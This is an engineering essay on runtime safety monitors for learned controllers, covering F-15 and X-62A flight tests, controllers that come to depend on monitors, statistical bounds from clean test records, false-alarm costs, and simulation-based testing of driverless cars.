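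*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, reports that in the 2006 flight tests the limiter caused no needless trips in normal flying and a few disconnections in aggressive flying. The team ruled out larger stabilator failures because the jolt when a disconnection returned the aircraft to the conventional control laws would have been excessive. For formation flying, they kept the F-15 further from the other aircraft than usual in case the system disconnected unexpectedly.

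The team relied on an indirect signal in these flights after first trying to run the loads model on board as the safety monitor. The model would have checked for excessive loads directly, but it predicted 45 loads on different parts of the aircraft and needed more memory than the flight processor had. The team instead ran it before flights and in the control room, and chose conditions in which it predicted at most 70 percent of the design limit load. The measured loads mostly stayed below 70 percent, but a few on the ailerons reached 84 percent. Bomben and colleagues later concluded that the model would not have been accurate enough for an on-board monitor even if it had fit in memory.

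### How harm gets past a limit

A limit on each command cannot rule out a harmful series of commands. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a safety system with a human pilot on the X-62A, a modified F-16. In one test, the system kept the commanded normal acceleration between 0.2 and 4 g. Either extreme is harmless for a moment, but according to the paper's equations of motion, an aircraft flying level at 200 metres per second that holds 0.2 g for ten seconds drops about 380 metres and ends with its nose about 22 degrees down. It could hit the ground with every acceleration command inside the range. Singletary and colleagues therefore enforced a minimum altitude separately, with a check that accounts for whether the aircraft still has room to recover.

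The F-15's floating limiter has a similar gap. Commands inside the window may change at full speed because, as Larson and colleagues explain, they do not persist in one direction long enough to cause trouble. A command that swings back and forth does not persist in one direction either, but the oscillation itself can cause trouble. Bomben and colleagues found that with a stabilator locked and the networks on, the aircraft was much more prone to pitch oscillations sustained by the pilot's own corrections. These oscillations made the aircraft harder to fly but did not damage it, and a limiter designed for hardovers could not be expected to stop them.

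Late trips are most likely when the limit applies to the plant's response. After a breach, the response keeps growing while the monitor reacts, the control surfaces move, and the fallback counters the motion that has built up. Bill Gray, chief test pilot of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, told The Air Current that after a trip on the X-62A, "things still look like they're going bad initially", and then they slowly improve.

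Limiting the command reduces the overshoot but may not remove it. In the model Singletary and colleagues used, the aircraft's acceleration could never exceed the commanded value, so limiting the command guaranteed that the acceleration would stay in range. On the real aircraft, the acceleration exceeded the limits by fractions of a g. This is a good result, because the pilot had deliberately asked for far more than the system allowed. It also shows why engineers should measure the peak even when, according to their equations, it can't exceed the limit.

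A limit on how fast a command can change may also miss a fault that grows slowly. On the F-15, once a stabilator has been locked for a few seconds, the pitch window can move by 90°/s² every second. A command that grows slightly slower than that would stay inside the window and reach the range limit of 300°/s² in about three and a half seconds. Just before the range check tripped, the aircraft would be receiving roughly five times what a hardover could deliver. The fixed limits on acceleration might trip first, but the team added the floating limiter because those limits trip late. The load simulations that Larson and colleagues describe used hardovers, the faults this monitor handles best.

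The project's own tests showed slower growth. The conference version of Larson and colleagues' paper includes a record from piloted simulator runs with no failure inserted. Four weights in the yaw network kept growing throughout each test, and the yaw command grew with them. The team accepted the result because the weights remained much smaller than one and disconnecting the networks disturbed the aircraft by less than 0.1 g sideways. The tests could not show where the growth would have ended. If such growth continues for long, the eventual trip can itself be violent, because it suddenly removes a large correction that the aircraft has come to need.

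Retraining the controller does not invalidate a limit based on what the plant can withstand, since the wings are as strong as before. However, the new controller may approach the limit faster and overshoot it by more. Engineers can keep the limit unchanged only if they set it for the fastest approach the motors allow, as in the earlier robot arm example.

Limits based on the old controller's behaviour, such as the floating limiter's drift rates, are more likely to become unsuitable when the controller changes. On the F-15, the team could change the networks' gains, dead zones and weight limits by loading a new configuration file, without rebuilding the flight software. This saved a great deal of work, but it also made it easy to change the controller while keeping a monitor tuned for the previous version. The software can't detect that the old drift rates no longer suit the new gains, so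 someone has to repeat the fault tests.

### Controllers that come to depend on the monitor

Engineers sometimes train a controller with the monitor running, so that the controller can explore without causing damage. The controller may then learn to rely on the monitor's corrections. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, looked for this reliance by training 880 controllers in simulation. The controllers learned by trial and error from a numerical reward. For each set-up, the researchers trained ten controllers that differed only in the random numbers used in training, then tested each one 100 times with the monitor on and with it off.

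In the clearest case, a controller had to dock one spacecraft with another in two dimensions. The monitor enforced a speed limit that tightened on approach, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres. It decided whether to intervene by simulating where its fallback would take the spacecraft. In some set-ups, the controller lost a little reward whenever the monitor intervened.

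| Task and training | Success with monitor on | Success with monitor off |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, no penalty | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum, penalty | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking, penalty | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking, penalty | 89% | 92% |

In a test with the monitor on, the first group of 2D docking controllers would have looked like the best of all the docking controllers. With the monitor off, they failed two attempts in three, and their average score fell from 2 to −22. Only the penalty for exceeding the speed limit is large enough to produce such a score, so these controllers had evidently not learned to slow down.

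The way the learning algorithm records training data may explain the controller's dependence on the monitor. When the monitor replaced an unsafe command, the data still paired the controller's own command with the reward that followed, so flying too fast appeared to lead to a safe approach. The penalty counteracts this by lowering the reward for unsafe commands. Hamilton and colleagues found dependence less likely with the penalty, although the 2D docking result shows that it did not always prevent dependence.

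The effect appeared in only some set-ups, and within a set-up it affected only some of the ten controllers. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a monitor always carries the risk, and that which controllers become dependent is largely a matter of chance. An engineer who tests one controller and finds it independent therefore cannot assume that the next one from the same training process will be too. In the experiments, the most reliable approach was to train without the monitor and penalise violations of the safety rules directly, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real robot.

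*Learning When to Act* (2026) also reports worse control after the researchers removed a monitor and its penalty. On a simulated quadrotor, one measure of the state's deviation from its target tripled. But the researchers appear to have retrained the controllers without the monitor, so the result shows that the monitor helped training, not that a finished controller depends on it.

A controller's dependence on its monitor matters even if nobody intends to switch the monitor off. The engineers may have approved the fallback for rare emergencies, while the controller relies on it in routine operation. Any fault in the monitor then removes part of the normal control system. The frequent interventions may also look reassuring in the log, because each one prevented a violation.

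### Why an absence of trips is weak evidence

If a monitor never trips, the controller may have been safe, or the monitor may have missed a danger. Even if every run was safe, the record does not show whether the monitor would have detected a fault. Long operation without incident can support a claim about how often the controller fails, but engineers need runs that contain failures to measure how often the monitor misses them.

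The claim about the controller is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose the controller fails in a fraction p of all runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For all but very small n, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

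| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound. The bound is only the rate above which that many runs without a failure would be surprising. Engineers need twice as many clean runs to halve the bound, and if one run fails, they have to calculate a new, higher bound.

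### The X-62A's clean record

The X-62A shows that a short clean record can prove little. In late 2022, DARPA, the US defence research agency, and the Air Force began letting learned controllers fly this aircraft with safety pilots on board. According to The Air Current, the aircraft's safety system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The Air Force had proven this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when it installed the learned controllers. Gray regarded that as hugely important because the controllers were completely unproven.

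*First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports 21 missions before the first dogfights against human pilots. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, said the pilots on board never had to take control from the AI. If the missions were independent, the upper bound on the takeover rate is 13 percent per mission. A controller that required a takeover on one mission in ten would have had an 11 percent chance of completing all 21 without one.

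The number of missions is uncertain. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), an article from the Air Force's 412th Test Wing, also gives the number 21, but as the total from the installation of the first controllers to the dogfights, which would mean that fewer than 21 missions came before the dogfights. Kohler also makes a narrower safety claim, that the test pilots did not use the safety switch during the dogfights. Aerospace America supports the broader claim, reporting that the two pilots aboard each flight never had to take over. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 flights in December 2022, which DARPA's controllers shared with those of another programme. A clean record on those 12 alone would give a bound of 22 percent.

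A more serious problem is the assumption that the flights were repeated trials of one controller. Kohler reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across the 21 flights. According to Aerospace America, the team often made changes overnight and flew controllers from four suppliers. If each of the four had flown five missions, the bound for each would be 45 percent. At best, the 13 percent figure describes the programme as a whole, including its engineers' habit of fixing problems between flights, so it does not apply to the next version of the software.

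An official quoted by AFRL credits the safety trips with making the fast changes possible, because the engineers could update a controller and fly it again within hours. The practice has continued. *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (The Aviationist, 2026) reports more than 100 test points for a new controller, with corrected code back on the aircraft within hours. Engineers working this way learn a lot from each flight, but they don't collect many flights of the same controller.

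Testers can also easily count the wrong unit. DefenseScoop reports 27 autonomous interceptions on the X-62A across eight flights. If all 27 went perfectly, treating them as independent runs would give an upper bound of about 11 percent on the failure rate per interception. But interceptions on the same flight share the weather, the software and the condition of the aircraft, so they provide less evidence than independent runs would. Counting the eight flights instead gives a bound of 31 percent per flight.

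A takeover also differs from a trip, because a pilot decides to disconnect the controller in a takeover, whereas the safety system trips automatically. Even if pilots never had to take control, the system could have tripped any number of times, and some of those trips could have prevented accidents. The controller could also have behaved unsafely without the pilots or the system noticing.

The number of takeovers depends on the pilots as well as the controller. A nervous pilot intervenes when nothing is wrong, and one who trusts the controller too much may wait too long. DARPA (2023) studied this trust in simulators and planned separate flights to calibrate it. Zero takeovers show that experienced pilots, watching closely, did not judge the controller's behaviour alarming enough to take over. That is useful, but to estimate the controller's failure rate, engineers would also need the number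 of automatic trips and a simulation of what would have happened without each one.

### A test procedure

A test for false reassurance should start by defining harm with a number that does not depend on the limit being tested. For the F-15's structure, that number was 80 percent of the design limit load. A criterion such as "the monitor trips when the signal passes its limit" only tests whether the software correctly compares the signal with the limit.

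Next, engineers should choose faults to test, including hardovers as well as commands that grow just slower than the monitor's drift rate, constant errors below the limit, oscillations inside the permitted range and commands frozen at their last value. They should keep some of these faults out of the tuning and use them only in the final test. People can also look for weaknesses directly, as the pilots did when they tried to push the X-62A past its limits.

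Engineers should inject each fault at many points in the plant's operation. Injecting it at regular intervals, as the F-15 team did every half second, is a good way to find the worst moment. It is less suitable for estimating a rate, because runs half a second apart in one manoeuvre are nearly the same experiment. Forty such runs without a failure do not justify the 7 percent bound that 40 independent runs would give. To estimate a rate, engineers should choose the starting state, the fault and its timing at random.

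They should then run every case twice in the simulator, once with the monitor on and once with it off. The run with the monitor off shows whether harm would have followed, which an operating log cannot show. A few pairs of runs without faults will also show whether the controller depends on the monitor.

In the runs with the monitor on, the tester should record the highest value the harmful quantity reaches before the plant has settled under the fallback. If this peak exceeds the harmful value, the run is a miss, regardless of whether or when the monitor tripped. The trip time is still useful for working out what went wrong. By this rule, the F-15's pitch hardover counts as a miss even though the monitor tripped at 6 g.

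The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of cases that caused harm with the monitor off. Including harmless cases would make the monitor look better without testing it. For 300 harmful cases drawn independently, the results would read as follows:

| Misses in 300 harmful cases | Observed miss rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
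| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |

The bound should appear beside the observed rate, together with the worst peak and the list of faults. The bound applies only to faults like those on the list, in the proportions the engineers drew them, and only to the combination of controller, monitor and fallback they tested. If any of the three changes, they have to run the test again.

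## Testing for false alarms and weighing the cost of a shutdown

To tell whether a trip was a false alarm, engineers have to let the run finish and see whether it ends well. The simplest way is to have the monitor record its trips without shutting down the learned controller. The false-alarm rate is then the share of successful runs with a recorded trip. This works on the real plant wherever engineers can accept an occasional failure.

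### How repeated checks multiply false alarms

A monitor may check its limit dozens of times a second, and a single breach during a good run causes a false alarm. Suppose a healthy controller has a 1 percent chance of breaching the limit at each check, and the checks are independent. At 50 checks a second, a two-second run has 100 checks. The chance of passing all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so about 63 percent of good runs end in a false alarm. To keep the false alarm rate at 5 percent per run, engineers would have to cut the chance of a breach at each check to about 0.05 percent.

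The same problem occurs in statistical experiments. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that a classical test fixes the amount of data in advance, so its error rate no longer holds if someone checks the result after every new reading and stops as soon as it seems significant.

Real readings are rarely independent, because a robot's state hardly changes in a fiftieth of a second. This reduces the inflation in false alarms but doesn't remove it. Römer and colleagues compared limits that a chosen share of successful runs met at each time step, taken separately, with limits that the same share met for the whole run. They averaged their results over shares from 90 to 99 percent.

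| How they set the limit | Successful runs without an alarm | Failures detected | Average time of the alarm, as a share of the longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each time step | 65% | 91% | 0.30 |
| For whole runs, varying over time | 84% | 72% | 0.47 |
| For whole runs, constant | 87% | 59% | 0.45 |

The limits for separate steps stopped about a third of the good runs. The whole-run limits also stopped more good runs than they should have, probably because some test runs used deliberately altered scenes, which the guarantee doesn't cover. But the whole-run limits missed more failures and tripped later, so Römer and colleagues preferred the limits for separate steps. Whether this was the right choice depends on the consequences of a false alarm.

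### Counters, windows and whole runs

A persistence counter, like the one on the F-15, filters out brief breaches. The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) raises an alarm only after its score has stayed above the limit for three consecutive camera frames. If each check had an independent 1 percent chance of a breach, three breaches in a row would occur in about one of every 10,000 runs of 100 checks.

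The counter helps much less if breaches tend to last. Suppose the signal still spends 1 percent of the time above its limit, but each breach has a 90 percent chance of continuing at the next check. About 10 percent of good runs would trip without a counter, and about 8 percent still would with a count of three. The count has to be longer than most harmless disturbances, but every extra step delays the response to a real fault.

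Adding up the score over a sliding window has a similar effect. When Römer and colleagues judged each time step on its own, the monitors flagged most successful runs. A window removed many of these alarms and delayed detection only slightly. But when the score was added up from the start of the run, the monitors detected failures late, and mainly from the greater length of the failed runs.

Conformal calibration on the peaks of whole runs automatically accounts for dependence between checks in the same run, because each peak already reflects all of that run's checks. It can still produce a loose limit when there are few runs. Huang and colleagues used 19 successful runs per task and set each limit at the highest of the 19 peaks, so one unusually rough successful run could have raised the limit for its task and let some failures go undetected.

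### Evidence that accumulates

Anytime-valid monitoring bounds the false-alarm rate without a set of calibration runs. Engineers state a claim that should hold during normal operation, and the monitor keeps a running measure of the evidence against it, starting at 1. At each check, the monitor multiplies this measure by a factor that is above 1 for a surprising reading and below 1 for an ordinary one. Engineers choose the factors so that they average at most 1 if the claim is true.

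The evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who bets against the claim at fair odds. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to get richer, and the chance of ever turning 1 coin into 20 is at most 1 in 20. More generally, Ville's inequality says that if the claim is true, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5 percent, the monitor raises the alarm when the evidence reaches 1/0.05 = 20. The bound holds however often the monitor checks.

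*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) illustrates this with a robot that sometimes ends up closer to an obstacle than predicted. Suppose the claim is that the chance of such a surprise never exceeds 10 percent, whatever happened before. The monitor could multiply the evidence by 2.8 after a surprise and by 0.8 after an ordinary step, since 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. One surprise followed by five ordinary steps leaves the evidence at 0.92, while three surprises in a row bring it to 22 and set off the alarm. If surprises occur in 30 percent of steps, the evidence typically reaches 20 after about 20 steps.

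*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to learned safety certificates. A barrier certificate gives every state a danger value. The value is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average does not rise from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the danger value at the start, so a run that starts at 0.05 is at least 95 percent likely to stay safe.

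When a neural network learns the danger value from data, the condition on its average change may fail in states the data did not cover, or after the plant has changed. The monitor tests this condition, using the factor

1 + λ × (new danger value − old danger value)

Here λ is the size of the bet. The monitor sets it before each step, based on recent changes in the danger value, and keeps it small enough that the evidence cannot become negative.

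Cao and colleagues first tested two valid certificates with a 5 percent target, simulating 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states. Even from the worst starting state, 0.9 percent of runs raised an alarm. With two invalid certificates, the alarm rate exceeded 5 percent for about 80 percent of the starting states.

They then tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm with a learned controller, in 180 runs with injected faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a set workspace. To get early alarms, they used a threshold that starts low and rises during the run, which weakens the guarantee from 10 percent to about 27 percent. No run without a fault raised an alarm. Stopping the arm at the alarm cut the number of unsafe runs from 83 (46.11 percent) to 19 (10.56 percent). With the ordinary constant threshold, 22 percent of the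 runs were still unsafe. In many of the misses, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up.

An alarm from this monitor means that the certificate is unreliable, not that harm is expected. In one of the simpler test systems, 47 percent of a million runs raised an alarm, although none left the safe region. On the arm, 137 of the 180 runs raised an alarm, but only 83 would have left the workspace, so at least 54 alarms prevented no exit. Those were false alarms about the plant, even though the certificate was unreliable. Stopping the arm prevented few completions here because the faults had already ruined most of the runs. The arm completed its task in 12 runs without the stop and in 10 with it.

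The bound of α also depends on its assumptions. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested an anytime-valid monitor on programs that forecast quantities such as electricity use, traffic and weather. With α at 5 percent, at most about 7 of 135 runs on uncorrupted data should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did. The same code raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial data that met its assumption that the scores were equally likely to occur in any order. The real scores broke that assumption because successive forecast errors depend on one another.

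The test that Cao and colleagues use allows such dependence because its claim is about the next step, given everything that has happened so far. But the monitor must observe the plant's state, and noisy sensors may make that difficult. Han and Qu recommend reporting the number of alarms on clean data beside any claim of this kind, and for a learned controller, a silent monitor can count them.

### What an alarm is worth

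Engineers can't tell whether a 5 percent false-alarm rate is low enough until they know how much harm and good the alarms do. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured both in RESCUE with two learned controllers, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into arm movements. The controllers made 1,562 attempts at simulated tabletop tasks and failed 262 times, always by running out of time at step 220.

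The simulator saved the complete state of the robot and the controller every 8 or 10 steps. The researchers restored 10,083 of these states and ran each one forward several times, which gave 128,340 simulated branches. In some branches, the controller continued. In others, the arm first carried out a scripted recovery in which it froze, sometimes lowered and released what it was holding, and backed away before the controller resumed. Small random disturbances made the branches differ, so the researchers could estimate the chance of success from the share that succeeded. They calculated the cost of the remaining option, stopping and resetting, without simulating it.

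This comparison is fair only if restoring a state does not change what happens next. To check this, the researchers replayed 3,000 saved states with the same random numbers, and every replay reproduced the recorded joint movements exactly.

They then looked for the last point in each failed run at which the robot still had at least a 50 percent chance of finishing in the remaining time. Such a point is called salvageable here, because "recoverable" refers to the plant's safety. On the harder set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times. Only 14 of these runs had a salvageable point if the controller continued, and 34 did if the scripted recovery was also available. In the other 32, an alarm at any saved point could at most have saved time. For a deliberately weakened version of the controller, however, recovery reduced the number of runs with a salvageable point from 50 to 43 out of 51.

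Many alarms came too late. Among failed runs that had both an alarm and a salvageable point under continuation, every monitor tripped after the last salvageable point more than half the time. In the 14 OpenVLA-OFT runs, the median last salvageable point was step 44, but a monitor that trips when the arm stops making progress tripped at step 133 on average. An alarm at a random moment would also have been late in about 73 percent of OpenVLA-OFT's salvageable failures, so the alarms were late partly because these runs became unsalvageable so early.

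To compare costs, the researchers counted one reset as 1 and set the price of time so that a typical successful run cost 0.1. Stopping a doomed run early saves time, whereas a false alarm wastes a reset and requires another attempt. Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure at the first step could afford false alarms in only 2.0 to 3.3 percent of successful runs. The real monitors did worse, although the researchers had set them all for 5 percent:

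| Monitored signal | Controller | False-alarm rate in the test | Extra cost per completed task, in resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of progress | OpenVLA-OFT | 7.25% | 0.08 |
| Activity inside the network | OpenVLA-OFT | 26.5% | 0.50 |
| Disagreement between sampled actions | π0.5 | 2.3% | 0.02 |

The 26.5 percent is an average over three trainings of the monitor. Each was tested on tasks it had not seen, which is probably why its limit no longer fitted. The monitor with a rate of 2.3 percent stayed within the ideal detector's range but still caused more loss than it prevented, because it missed some failures and caught the others late.

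The real monitors passed on standard measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons on these and similar tests. None of the 15 cost comparisons showed a monitor to be better than never intervening. When the researchers chose the limits to minimise cost, the limit never tripped during testing in five of the eight set-ups.

Monitors may still be useful despite these results. One saved resets, and possibly money, on a weakened controller that failed in 34 percent of its attempts. Switching the response from a reset to the scripted recovery cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13. Most importantly, the cost covers only the time and resets needed to complete a task, not injury or damage. Every failure was a robot running out of time, so a monitor had nothing worse to prevent.

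### The break-even false-alarm rate

Engineers can calculate the tolerable false-alarm rate for their own plant from ordinary logs. The formula of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues needs these quantities, here with invented values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of attempts that fail without a monitor | 0.1 |
| d | Share of failures the monitor detects | 0.8 |
| c | Cost of one step, in resets | 0.002 |
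| T_f | Step at which a failure ends | 220 |
| t_d | Step at which the monitor detects it | 100 |
| T_s | Length of a successful run | 100 |
| t_fa | Step at which a false alarm occurs | 50 |

Start with the cost C of completing one task without a monitor. Each completed task includes one successful run, which costs c·T_s. It also includes p/(1 − p) failed attempts on average, each of which costs its running time and a reset:

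C = c·T_s + p/(1 − p) · (1 + c·T_f) = 0.2 + 0.111 × 1.44 = 0.36

A failed run needs a reset with or without the monitor, so a correct alarm saves only the remaining running time, c·(T_f − t_d) = 0.24. A false alarm adds a reset and a whole new task at cost C, but saves the running time that the interrupted run no longer needs. The net increase is 1 − 0.1 + 0.36 = 1.26, about five times what a correct alarm saves.

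In 1,000 attempts, the monitor detects 80 of the 100 failures and saves 80 × 0.24 = 19.2 resets. This pays for 19.2 / 1.26, or about 15, false alarms among the 900 successful runs, a rate of 1.7 percent. The general formula for the break-even rate f* is

f* = p/(1 − p) · d·c·(T_f − t_d) / (1 + c·(t_fa − T_s) + C)

Engineers would need about 176 independent successful runs without an alarm to show with 95 percent confidence that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 1.7 percent.

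### When a missed failure does harm

Now suppose that every failure the monitor misses also does harm worth H resets, and that every detection comes in time to prevent it. Each correct alarm then saves an additional H. Completing a task without a monitor becomes more expensive too, by p/(1 − p) · H, and so does the new attempt after a false alarm. The break-even rate becomes

f* = p/(1 − p) · d·(c·(T_f − t_d) + H) / (1 + c·(t_fa − T_s) + C + p/(1 − p) · H)

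| Harm per missed failure, in resets | Tolerable false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 8.0% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 100 | 72% |

Römer and colleagues preferred a separate limit for each time step, but these limits stopped 35 percent of good runs. On these figures, that false alarm rate would make no sense for a robot whose failures only waste time, but it would be acceptable if each failure did as much harm as ten resets.

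The tolerable false alarm rate never exceeds 80 percent, the share of failures the monitor detects, however much harm a failure causes. If the monitor interrupts 80 percent of good runs, the robot needs five times as many attempts to finish its work and has five times as many failures. The monitor misses one in five of them, so the total harm is the same as without the monitor.

Alarms that come too late to prevent harm lower the tolerable rate of false alarms. If half the detections are late and the harm is 10, the tolerable rate falls from 38 percent to 20 percent. An evaluation that counts late alarms as successes would make a monitor that trips far too often seem acceptable.

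### Shutdowns that do harm

The calculation so far leaves out any harm from a shutdown. If each shutdown does harm equal to 1 reset, and a missed failure still does harm equal to 10 resets, the tolerable rate falls from 38 percent to 24 percent. If a shutdown does as much harm as the failure it prevents, the tolerable rate is 0.2 percent.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi, which could not stop in time. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reports that it pulled the pedestrian forward and stopped on top of them.

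The collision was real, not a false alarm, but the car's response to it caused further harm. Leaving the traffic lane makes sense after many collisions, but not when a person is on the ground in front of the car. Cruise told NHTSA that its software might pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after such a collision, and NHTSA warned that further movement can increase the risk of injury. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that all 950 vehicles had the defect. Testing whether the software detected collisions would not have revealed the defect. Engineers have to test the fallback from the states in which it is triggered, including those just after a crash.

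An automatic response can also worsen the condition that triggers it. In the forecasting programs that Han and Qu tested, each alarm made the program adapt faster to new data. During one disturbance in the weather data, alarms recurred every 5 to 10 steps and kept the faster adaptation switched on. At the worst moment, one program's error was 12 times what it was without the monitor. A controller whose fallback disturbs the monitored signal could enter a similar loop.

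### Operators who switch the monitor off

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 hit high ground on its approach to Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. A ground-based system could warn air traffic controllers when an aircraft flew too low, but the Federal Aviation Administration had deliberately inhibited it at Guam. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, put most of the blame on the crew but named the inhibition as a contributing factor.

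FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reports that controllers had turned off the audible alarm because of nuisance alerts, while the accident summary in FAA's *Boeing 747-300* attributes the inhibition to "reliability concerns". On either account, people disabled a working safeguard because they found its warnings a problem.

Suppose a monitor detects 80 percent of failures and has a 5 percent false-alarm rate. If one attempt in ten fails, 1,000 attempts produce 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so most alarms deserve attention. If one attempt in a thousand fails, the same monitor produces about 62 false alarms for every correct one, and an operator who ignores every alarm will be right 98 percent of the time. Operators therefore learn to trust the monitor less as the controller improves.

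The break-even formula leaves this out because it assumes the detection rate stays the same as the false-alarm rate rises. If operators act on only half the alarms, a monitor that detected 80 percent of failures in testing prevents at most 40 percent in service. If they switch it off, it prevents none. A tolerable rate of 38 or 72 percent is therefore realistic only where the trip is automatic and nobody nearby can disable it. Where people have to respond, engineers should also work out how many false alarms each operator will face in a shift. A robot that completes 200 tasks a day with a 5 percent false-alarm rate will interrupt its operator unnecessarily about ten times a day.

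## Simulating the controller's behaviour before deployment

The F-15 team used simulation mainly to test and tune its limits. Engineers can also use simulation as the safety criterion, approving a learned controller only if few enough of its simulated runs end in harm.

### The case for judging whole rollouts

A driverless car might run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to argue that no fixed rule can define correct driving. A check on red lights would count the manoeuvre as a failure, whereas a simulation can show whether the car hits anyone as it crosses the junction. Errors inside the controller can also be harmless. *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Sharifi, 2024) describes a car that mistakes an animal on the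 road for a pedestrian and stops, which is the right response to either.

A rollout also covers the whole sequence of commands, so it can reveal harm from commands that would each pass a limit, as in the F-16's descent at 0.2 g. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that lingers in another driver's blind spot. None of its commands is dangerous on its own, but lingering there makes a collision more likely.

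*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) reports a failure that tests of separate components would have missed. The paper describes simulations of OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that uses a dashboard camera. In one rollout, the sun blinded the camera. The vision network correctly output high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but its best estimate had shifted too far forward. The planner used this estimate to plan a path that would have been safe if the estimate were right, and the vehicle accelerated into the car ahead.

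Simulation also covers situations that are too rare or too dangerous to test on the road. O'Kelly and colleagues cite an estimate that driverless cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. Simulated crashes hurt nobody and cost little. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports computing costs of between 2 and 52 cents for each crash found in a commercial self-driving truck's software.

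### The procedure

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) illustrates most of the steps. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, open-source software for driverless cars, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test track.

Engineers freeze the controller by recording the exact network weights, settings and software version, along with the monitor and fallback if these will also operate. The simulation results apply only to that combination. In one Autoware rollout, another car edged into a roundabout, and the software got stuck trying to replan its path. The developers later fixed the fault, but after such a fix the old results no longer describe the software. Message timing is also part of the combination being tested. OpenPilot's components exchange messages in an order that varies, so Norden and colleagues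 forced them to run in a fixed sequence. This makes a crash repeatable, but it can also hide crashes that depend on timing.

The definition of harm should be a yes-or-no check on the whole rollout. For Autoware, harm meant any collision during a lap of the track, and the researchers sorted collisions into four classes by the difference in speed at impact, from under 5 to over 15 miles per hour. Other studies count harm when the shortest time to collision in a rollout falls below a threshold. Time to collision is the time left before two vehicles would touch if they kept moving as they were. Small choices in the definition can change which events count as harm. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the car, which gave sideswipes lower values than front or rear collisions, so many of the dangerous events they found were sideswipes. Rollout length also matters.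 Norden and colleagues stopped their rollouts after ten seconds, so a mistake in the ninth second might not have had time to cause a crash.

A failure probability means little unless engineers say which situations and faults they simulated and how often each occurs. Liu and colleagues modelled traffic on recorded human driving. Because such recordings contain few crashes, the researchers made simulated human drivers occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle, and adjusted the error rates until the mix of crash types resembled real statistics. The simulated drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records, partly because of this adjustment.

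The simulation also needs probabilities for faults, including sensor noise, delays and broken actuators. The Autoware campaign left out sensor errors by giving the software the exact position of every vehicle, so its crash rate reflects only the software's decisions. Liu and colleagues suggest adding simulated sensor data, possibly from learned video simulators.

The simulation has to run the controller and plant together, so that the controller's commands change what happens next, including how other drivers respond. Replaying recorded traffic is not enough, because the recorded cars would not react. According to *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), a testing program needs only four functions from the simulator: load a state, advance one step, report whether the rollout is over, and report whether it failed.

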